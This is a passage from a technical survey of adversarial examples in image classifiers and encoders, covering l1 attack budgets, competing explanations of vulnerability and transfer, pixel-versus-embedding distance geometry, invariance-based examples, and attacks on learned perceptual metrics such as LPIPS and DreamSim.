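Most of this work used $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$. Attacks under an $\ell_1$ budget were less effective, and Croce and Hein found that one cause was careless treatment of the pixel range. The steepest $\ell_1$ step puts the whole budget on one value, but each value can change by at most 1, so a budget of 12 does not fit. The correct step pushes values to 0 or 1, starting with those that have the largest gradients, until the budget runs out. On a random image, a budget of 12 changes more than 24 values on average. Earlier attacks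 also projected first onto the $\ell_1$ budget and then onto the valid range, which left part of the budget unspent. Exact projection made the attack stronger and showed that earlier estimates of $\ell_1$ robustness were too high.

An $\ell_1$ budget also lets the attacker choose how to distribute the change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. They tested three attacks on six combinations of dataset and undefended network. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. With Croce and Hein's attack on an ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%, and the capped perturbations also satisfy the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet. On undefended networks, the same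 total change therefore works almost as well when spread thinly as when concentrated in the isolated bright dots that $\ell_1$ attacks tend to produce.

However, the attacker has to enforce the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations instead, one attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3.8%, compared with about 92% when the cap was applied throughout the search. A measured success rate therefore depends on the search as well as on the budget. On one ImageNet network, adding a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate from 63.5% to 78.8%. Every capped perturbation was also available to the uncapped attack, but its search had failed to find them. On another network, running each attack five times instead of once halved a similar gap, from four percentage points to two.

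*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) also combines a total budget with local limits. Its attack may change values by 4/255 on average, with individual limits of around 12/255, and concentrates the change on the pixels that most affect the correct label's score. An $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255 has the same total budget but can use all of it only by changing every value by 4/255. Allocating the budget according to the network's sensitivities gave a further improvement on all three datasets.

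Results for defended networks are more mixed. Shirian and colleagues tested two transformer networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, Croce and Hein's attack lost more than 5% of its success under even the loosest cap, 64/255. This would be expected if training against small changes everywhere leaves a network exposed to large changes in a few places. A second attack, SLIDE, lost no success on the ImageNet network under a cap of 4/255, which does not fit this pattern. But without a cap it succeeded on only 6% of images there, compared with 21% for Croce and Hein's attack, so its result is weak evidence either way.

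## Why small perturbations change the answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a change too small to alter a picture's content can alter a network's answer. Some attribute it to accidents of a particular training run, others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or patterns in the training data. More than one explanation can be true, since different attacks may exploit different weaknesses. The most useful test is whether adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made to fool one network also fool another. If a flaw is unique to one network, there is no reason to expect examples that exploit it to transfer.

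### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. Each pocket is so small that random sampling almost never lands in it, yet nearly every image has one close by, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. This explanation assumes that a deep network is a very irregular function and that training data are too sparse to smooth it out. It fits the finding that random noise rarely causes errors, while a much smaller, deliberately chosen change does.

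The idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets does not explain why they transfer between models, since two networks trained from different random starting weights should have their pockets in different places. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when they moved an image steadily along the fast gradient sign direction, the network kept giving a wrong answer over a wide range of distances, so the errors filled broad regions. Averaging several models should cancel errors peculiar to any single training run, but it did not make the models much less vulnerable.

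### Excessive linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite cause, that networks are too regular. Designers choose almost linear components because they make networks easier to train, but a linear score adds up tiny changes across many inputs, as in the worked example with 150,528 values. The paper's best evidence is that the same failure occurs in models too simple to contain pockets. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after one gradient sign step at a budget of 0.25.

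The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function, they should be sensitive in the same directions and make the same mistakes. On adversarial digits that both a deep network and a linear classifier misclassified, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network on 54.3% of the digits they both misclassified.

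But linearity and high dimension do not by themselves make a model fragile. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the image's own contribution to the score can also grow with the number of pixels. In a toy task from Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, each image is entirely white ($+1$ everywhere) or entirely black ($-1$), with pixel noise of up to 0.1. If a linear classifier gives each of $n$ pixels weight $m$, a noiseless white image scores $mn$, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower that by at most $\epsilon mn$. Noise can lower it by at most another $0.1mn$, so the classifier resists every perturbation smaller than 0.9, however large $n$ is. A linear model is fragile only if its weights are spread over directions in which real images carry little signal, and the linear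 account does not explain why training should produce such weights.

### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of arguments does not depend on how a classifier computes its answer. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They proved that if a classifier misclassifies even a small constant fraction of a sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension.

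Suppose the errors form a cap at one end of a sphere of radius 1, the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. In a high dimension $d$, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 500$, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts at about $2.33/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.10$ along its axis. A typical point has a coordinate near zero on that axis, so it is only about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21. The networks that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained came close to this limit.

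*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved related results for classes spread through the cube of possible images. Its guarantees that adversarial examples exist weaken as a class becomes more concentrated, and nobody knows how concentrated natural images are. The black and white images above are so concentrated that almost perfect robustness is possible in any dimension.

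These theorems limit how robust a classifier can be, but ordinary image classifiers seem to be far less robust than any such limit allows. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the error on clean images but still made the network far more robust. If the clean error rate determined the distance to the nearest error, robustness should have gone down. The theorems also don't imply that two classifiers will make the same errors, so they don't predict that adversarial examples will transfer from one classifier to another.

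### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

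$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Features that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation are useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture that predicts "cat" as readily as it uses ears. An attacker can then reverse the texture without changing the ears. On this view, the network relies on real evidence that people don't use.

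Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such evidence:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "the next class in the list".
3. Perturb the image within a small budget (an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10) so that the classifier gives the target class.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
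5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, then test it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but its label is "cat", and only the perturbation connects the two. Even so, the new networks learned to classify ordinary photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
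|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower but more striking, because every image of a given class in that set, such as dogs, carries the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore get almost every test image wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

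In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until its embedding in an adversarially trained network matched that of the training image. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a partly robust classifier. This result held up less well in a replication by Crawford and colleagues, where such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% at 8/255. The perturbations that caused the classifier's errors mostly used non-robust features, so the new pictures had not prevented it from learning them.

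### The replies to Ilyas and colleagues

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of a set of replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) checked whether the perturbations contained faint traces of features that people would recognise. He trained a linear classifier using only ten features known to be robust. After training on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so visible features could account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-target set, it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The fixed-target experiment is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features.

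In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained on wrong labels without perturbing the images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those pictures and labels classified digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network has learned, a process known as distillation. The same could be true of the relabelled perturbed images, since the first classifier also gives each of them its new label.

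Nakkiran's experiment shows that this agreement is not enough. He built perturbations that make one network $f$ give the target class $t$ while ten other networks $f_i$ still give the true class $y$, by minimising

$$\text{loss}(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i[\text{loss}(f_i, x, y)].$$

At a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time. They transferred to a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds. Although the labels in both training sets matched the first network's predictions completely or almost completely, training on the PGD images gave 23.7% accuracy on clean images, and training on the non-transferring ones gave 2.5%. In the second case, the new network had mostly learned to map visible content to the wrong label.

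He also showed that overfitting can create adversarial examples in data without non-robust features. When he gave 10% of the black and white images wrong labels and trained a network until it fitted nearly all the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that some adversarial examples are bugs. They had claimed only that others are not bugs, so those would remain after the bugs were fixed.

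Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit flaws specific to one network and how often they exploit shared ones. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and recorded how much a perturbation changed the copies' combined output, as a fraction of the usual difference in output between images of the two classes. A fraction near zero means the flaw is specific to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful examples scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% did at 3/255, and only 0.2% did at 8/255. So something like pockets does exist, and it matters most for very small perturbations. At the usual budget, attacks on undefended networks almost always exploit flaws the copies share.

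The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its weights, cut the 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average $\ell_\infty$ change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. The measure uses agreement between copies as the sign of a real feature, so it cannot independently show that features cause transfer.

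### The dimpled manifold

Natural images fill only a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training first brings the decision boundary close to this sheet, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Every image is then close to the boundary in a direction that leads off the sheet, where no training image constrained the network. In support, they found that attacks confined to an approximation of the sheet needed larger perturbations, which also looked more meaningful.

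This account has difficulty explaining the relabelling experiments, because a step off the sheet need not contain any information about the target class. A defender could argue, as Wallace does, that the new network learns the old dimples from the relabelled images. But Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit the old boundary just as well, and the network trained on them did not learn it. To explain transfer, the account must also assume that the boundaries of separately trained networks bend in the same directions.

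### Interference between features in superposition

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store what they have learned. A layer with $d$ dimensions can represent more than $d$ features if it gives each one a direction $v_i$ and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works because few features are active in any one image. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the directions have unit length, the reading for feature $j$ is

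$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i,$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose a layer stores three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of $-0.5$. Lowering the first two by 0.1 each raises the reading for the third by 0.1, though nothing about the third has changed. With hundreds of features, an attacker can combine many such contributions, each of which would look irrelevant by itself.

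Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks packed more of them in and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition and halved the average interference between features. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they could control robustness but not superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a layer's activity into separate features, did so more accurately in more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect.

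*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) predicts the best $\ell_2$ perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ in a small linear network. With encoder $W_e$ and class directions $w_c$, that perturbation is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with zero for random directions. When the layer had one dimension for each class, so no directions needed to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

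Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers trained on photographs to see whether overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The mechanism therefore matters most in compressed networks. Such compression is common. ResNet-18, for example, classifies images into 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. Strong weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small, had a similar effect even without a built-in bottleneck. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

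### Which predictions about transfer have held

| Account | What it predicts about transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | Little or none | True of Nakkiran's examples and many very small perturbations, false of ordinary attacks |
| Linearity | Similar models err alike, and simple attacks transfer well | Partly held |
| High-dimensional geometry | No definite prediction | Not applicable |
| Non-robust features | Examples transfer between models that learn the same features | Held across architectures, much less across training methods |
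| Dimpled manifold | Examples transfer if the dimples match | No direct test |
| Superposition | Examples transfer if features overlap in the same way | Held in small synthetic networks |

Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction by training five architectures on the fixed-target set. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from that set. To test the superposition explanation, Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, which controls whether separately trained networks arrange their features alike. Transfer rose from 5% with independent inputs to 33% with paired inputs, and to 98% when the correlations left only one possible feature arrangement.

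Adversarial examples transfer unevenly between real classifiers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed examples on ResNet-50 at 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. The basic iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, the older convolutional network VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer only 7.5%. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but it did better on VGG-16, at 54.6%, and on the transformer, at 11.9%. This fits the linear account, in which models share the overall slope. The iterative attack probably adapts to details of ResNet-50. An attack that also uses gradients at nearby points fooled VGG-16 70.8% of the time and the transformer 31.9%, so extra steps help if they avoid fitting those details.

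A network's training method can matter more than its architecture for whether adversarial examples transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on labels with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture or matching two crops of it. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. So if transfer comes from shared features, the training objective helps determine which features networks share.

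### Small effects on people

If perturbations contain real information about a class, people might respond to it too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed perturbations of up to 32/255 on ten networks, with an added layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat or dog. As a control, they flipped the perturbation upside down, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. When the picture showed neither of the two options, they chose the targeted class more often than the 50% expected by chance. The average effect was modest, far smaller than the near-total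 failure of an undefended network.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations. People saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and chose, for instance, the more cat-like one. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255, they chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time. People had to pick one, as in Zhou and Firestone's study, so the result does not mean that anyone saw a cat.

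"Imperceptible" is a misleading word for these perturbations. In Redgrave and Czajka's trial, people were poor at telling whether a picture had a perturbation of 2/255, yet a change of that size can still influence a judgement. A pixel budget has to preserve the image's label, and a small bias in a forced choice does not threaten that. But the bias is evidence against the idea that perturbations are pure noise specific to one network, because such noise would give people no reason to lean towards the target class.

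### Real features or noise in an embedding

The same accounts predict different effects on embeddings. If an attack exploits a pocket, it relies on an accident of one encoder, and a second encoder should hardly respond. If it exploits non-robust features, the new embedding reflects real statistical evidence for the target, which similarly trained encoders should also pick up. Under superposition, the evidence is real for the features that the attacker changes, but the reading for the target is partly or wholly interference. The linear and geometric accounts explain why a small change in pixels can move an embedding far, but they do not explain whether the movement reflects real evidence.

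Attacks on labels also move embeddings towards the target class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) examined the last convolutional layer of three networks, using 500,000 targeted examples made from ImageNet photographs. The perturbed images were on average 20% to 27% closer to images of the target class than unperturbed images of the original class were. A unit that responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs also responded to other objects perturbed towards "bird", but not to real birds perturbed away from it. Gorton and Lewis found a similar disturbance in ResNet-18, where PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. This increase is consistent with interference but does not rule out other causes.

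Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control that closely resembles an embedding-matching attack. They repeated the companion experiment with an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one. The resulting images still looked like the unrelated images they started from, but their embeddings were close to those of the training images whose labels they carried. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a new network trained on such images classified 81.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changes that match an embedding can therefore contain a lot of information about the class. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these noise-like patterns are entangled with features people would recognise.

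How much of that information another encoder can use depends on how it was trained. Li and colleagues used four methods to train encoders on pictures of the same kind, and compared each with an encoder trained by the same method on natural images. In the worst case, the encoder reached only 31% of the accuracy of its natural-image counterpart, while encoders trained on pictures made with a robust network reached at least 79%. They also attacked single encoders by raising either a loss based on labels or a loss based on matching two versions of a picture. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other, so an attack that changes an encoder's labels can leave much of its other behaviour intact.

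## How pixel distance relates to embedding distance

Two images can be close in pixel space but far apart in embedding space, or the reverse. A pixel norm measures only the size of a change, while an encoder responds more strongly to some changes than to others of the same size. For small perturbations, a linear approximation of the encoder shows how large this mismatch can be.

### How an encoder stretches a perturbation

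An encoder $\phi$ turns the $n$ values of an image into an embedding of $D$ numbers. Its Jacobian at an image $x$, written $J$, is a matrix with $D$ rows and $n$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the embedding changes as the $j$-th pixel value rises. For a small perturbation,

$$\phi(x + \delta) \approx \phi(x) + J\delta.$$

The singular value decomposition of $J$ gives a set of perpendicular pixel directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$. Moving the image a distance $\epsilon$ along $v_i$ moves the embedding by $\epsilon\sigma_i$. The perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$ form a ball, and the embeddings they produce fill an ellipsoid with semi-axes $\epsilon\sigma_1, \epsilon\sigma_2, \dots$. The perturbations within an $\ell_\infty$ budget form a cube, which $J$ stretches and skews in the same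 way.

An attacker who wants to move the embedding as far as possible picks the direction with the largest singular value of $J$. Most other directions don't move the embedding, to a first approximation, because $J$ has at most $D$ nonzero singular values. For example, ResNet-18 reduces a photograph of 150,528 values to 512 numbers, so it has at least 150,016 such independent directions.

The singular values differ from image to image, but Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit that holds for all images. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and then sets negative results to zero, it can stretch a change by at most the largest singular value of $W$. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network. For AlexNet's eight main layers, the limits lie between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation steps. The true stretch is probably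 much smaller, because the product assumes that the change leaving each layer points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. A large limit therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, left and right, and a model's encoder multiplies the left by 10 and the right by 0.1. Its Jacobian is $\text{diag}(10, 0.1)$, and the linear formula is exact because the encoder is linear. A second encoder, with Jacobian $\text{diag}(0.5, 1)$, represents human judgement and serves as the reference.

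| Change to the image | Model's embedding moves | Reference embedding moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in the left pixel | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 in the right pixel | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The right-pixel change is ten times as large as the left-pixel change in every norm from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$, but it moves the model's embedding a tenth as far.

The left-pixel change shows oversensitivity, because the model's embedding moves a long way while the reference barely moves. The familiar adversarial example is a failure of this kind. The right-pixel change shows over-invariance, because the model's embedding hardly changes even though a person would notice a real difference.

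### Measuring the disagreement between two encoders

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how far one embedding can move while another stays nearly still, for text paraphrases rather than images. The attacker rewords a sentence so that its embedding in a reference model stays close to the original, while its embedding in a financial sentiment classifier moves far enough to change the prediction. Words cannot change by small amounts, so they approximate paraphrases near a sentence by a continuous variable $u$. Pixel values are already close to continuous, and the same algebra applies to them.

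Let $J_M$ and $J_P$ be the Jacobians of the model and the reference, and let $A = J_M^\top J_M$ and $B = J_P^\top J_P$. A small change $u$ moves the model's embedding by a squared distance of about $u^\top A u$ and the reference by about $u^\top B u$. If the attacker may move the reference by at most $\eta$, the problem is

$$\max_u\ u^\top A u \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top B u \leq \eta^2.$$

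The maximum is $\eta^2 \lambda^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest generalised eigenvalue, meaning the largest $\lambda$ that solves $Au = \lambda Bu$ for some nonzero $u$. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call $\lambda^*$ the attackability index.

In the two-pixel example, $A = \text{diag}(100, 0.01)$ and $B = \text{diag}(0.25, 1)$, so the generalised eigenvalues are 400 and 0.01. The model's embedding can move $\sqrt{400} = 20$ times as far as the reference embedding, which matches the ratio of 0.5 to 0.025 in the table. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the over-invariant direction, where the model's embedding moves only a tenth as far as the reference. Unlike the singular values of $J$, these ratios stay the same when a pixel's units change, so they do not depend on the choice of pixel norm.

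A large movement does not always change the answer, because a classifier may not use the part of the embedding that moved. Suppose the classifier decides by a weighted sum of the embedding, with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, and the image's embedding lies a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary. In the linear approximation, the attacker can reach the boundary once

$$\eta \geq \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{w^\top J_M B^{-1} J_M^\top w}}.$$

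With $\gamma = 0.4$, a classifier that uses only the left pixel's number is vulnerable once the reference may move by 0.02. A classifier that uses only the right pixel's number would be vulnerable only if the reference could move by 4 in the right pixel, which is impossible because that pixel's whole range is 1.

The formula works only if the reference responds at least slightly to every possible change, but an image encoder with a few hundred outputs does not respond to most pixel directions. If the model responds to one of those directions, the ratio is infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest either excluding such directions or adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $B$. For images, the second option means counting pixel distance as well as reference distance, so the measure again depends partly on the pixel norm.

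### Invariance-based adversarial examples

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines the two failures separately. Perturbation-based adversarial examples are the familiar kind. In an invariance-based example, the attacker alters the image so that its correct label changes but the model's output, which can be a label or the activations of any layer, stays the same.

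A model can avoid one failure completely and still be vulnerable to the other. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no perturbation-based adversarial examples. A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first sets every pixel below 0.5 to black and the rest to white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so small changes rarely affect the result, and the classifier is very robust under $\ell_\infty$. But adding a stroke just below the threshold can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader while leaving the processed image unchanged.

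The same failure can occur in a classifier that is almost perfect on random test points. Jacobsen and colleagues returned to the task of telling apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, this time with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier computes a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. Perturbation-based attacks find errors only on the outer sphere, where an attacker can shift some of a point's length into the ten ignored coordinates, so that it stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. Invariance-based attacks find errors only from the inner sphere. The attacker increases the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer does not change.

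One of Jacobsen and colleagues' photographs, like the goldfinch with a pineapple over it, shows that a norm cannot separate the two failures. The photograph, from ImageNet, is labeled "tennis ball" and also contains a strawberry. One altered version has a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 24.3, which they describe as imperceptible. Another version removes the ball with a change of length 23.2. A classifier that answers "tennis ball" for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 24.3 from the original must therefore give that answer even when the ball is gone. The first perturbation may be more visible than they suggest, but even plainly visible noise would leave the ball in the picture. If the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 24.3 is a typical change of about 16/255 per value, twice the budget at which most people in Redgrave and Czajka's trial noticed something.

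### Why too large a budget forces errors

Tramèr and colleagues turned this conflict into a general argument. Suppose an image $x$ has the correct label $y$, and the nearest image with a different correct label, $x'$, is a distance $d$ away. If the budget $\epsilon$ is larger than $d$, a classifier that labels $x$ correctly and never changes its answer within the budget must also label $x'$ as $y$, which is wrong. Better training cannot avoid this, because even a perfect classifier fails the usual test, as with the handwritten 3 that became a 5.

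If the test set contains two images with different labels at pixel distance $d$, no classifier can be robust around both at a radius of $d/2$ or more. The image midway between them lies within $d/2$ of each, so the classifier would have to give it both labels.

The distance $d$ also varies. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were much easier to turn into each other than other pairs. A single budget for a whole dataset must therefore be small enough for the closest pair, which makes it stricter than necessary for most other images.

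The argument that robust training can worsen over-invariance is clearer than the evidence that it does. To test this, Jacobsen and colleagues searched for a training digit of another class that nearly matched each MNIST digit after rotation, shifting or resizing. They then copied over only the groups of pixels that seemed to change the class. This altered about 26 pixels on average and changed people's label for 55% of the digits tested. A simpler method with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 changed the label for 21%.

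An undefended network agreed with people's new label on 54% of the successful 26-pixel examples, compared with 38% for a network defended against $\ell_0$ attacks. This supports the argument, but another defended network agreed 58% of the time. The undefended network and nearly all the defended ones were wrong on every $\ell_\infty$ example, so that comparison does not show whether defences did any harm.

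### Distances learned from human judgements

If pixel norms measure similarity poorly, a network's own embedding is an obvious alternative. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) developed the best-known distance of this kind, LPIPS, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They collected 484,000 human judgements on small image patches, mostly by showing people a patch with two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to the original. Pixel distances often give the wrong answer for blur, because blurring greatly changes how a picture looks but the change has a small $\ell_2$ norm.

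LPIPS compares two patches as follows:

1. Run both patches through a network trained for another purpose, such as classifying photographs, and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the vector of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one patch's vectors from the other's and multiply each entry by a weight learned from the human judgements.
4. Square and add the entries, average over positions, and add up the layers.

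In symbols, with $\hat{y}^l_p$ the scaled activations at position $p$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ the number of positions and $c_l$ the learned weights,

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \big\| c_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_p - \hat{y}^l_{0,p}) \big\|_2^2.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Only the weights $c_l$ are fitted to the human data, and the VGG network has 1,472 of them. Without this fitting, embedding distances from three classification networks matched human judgments 67.0% to 68.9% of the time across six test sets, compared with 63.2% for $\ell_2$. People scored 73.9% on the same measure because they often disagree with each other, so the embeddings closed a third to a half of the gap between $\ell_2$ and people. Untrained networks with random weights gave little improvement, which suggests that the benefit comes from training rather than from the architecture.

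Later distances use larger encoders and compare whole images. DreamSim combines three encoders fine-tuned on human comparisons of whole images, and it matches human judgments 96.2% of the time on its own test set. Two of the encoders are versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and the third is DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images.

### Attacks on learned distances

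A learned distance relies on a neural network, so it shares the network's weakness to small perturbations. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 comparisons from the LPIPS data, each between an original image and two distorted copies, on which all the human judges had agreed. They perturbed the copy that was closer to the original until the distance ranked it further away than the other copy. With PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of just under 4/255, they reversed 78% or 88% of the rankings that LPIPS had got right, depending on the network inside it.

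The attack also worked on plain $\ell_2$ distance, but in only 24% of cases. A perturbation changes an $\ell_2$ distance by at most the perturbation's length, so the attack can reverse a ranking only when the two distances are already close. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the perturbations were hard to see but did not repeat the human comparisons, so the claim that people's rankings would have stayed the same is an assumption, though a reasonable one for perturbations of that size.

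The newer distances are no more robust to attack. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) perturbed the reference picture in DreamSim's test by up to 4/255, and DreamSim's agreement with human judgments fell from 96.2% to 0.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attacker controlled the answer almost completely.

These attacks cause two problems if embedding distance serves as an attacker's budget. A faint perturbation that should be allowed can exceed the budget, and a drastic change that gives the image different content can fall within it. Croce and colleagues also demonstrated the second problem, which is more serious. They changed the pixels of a grey image until its CLIP embedding was close to that of a photograph, but the result looked like noise.

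Adversarial training can reduce the weakness. When Croce and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP encoders, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures. One encoder's agreement with people rose from 87.2% to between 90.6% and 92.3%, depending on the training method. Under attack, its agreement was still 74.3% to 81.9%, while the original encoder's fell to zero. This fits the geometric account, since responding less to faint perturbations should bring an encoder closer to human judgement. On the small patches of the LPIPS data, however, agreement under attack was only 19.0% to 26.8%.

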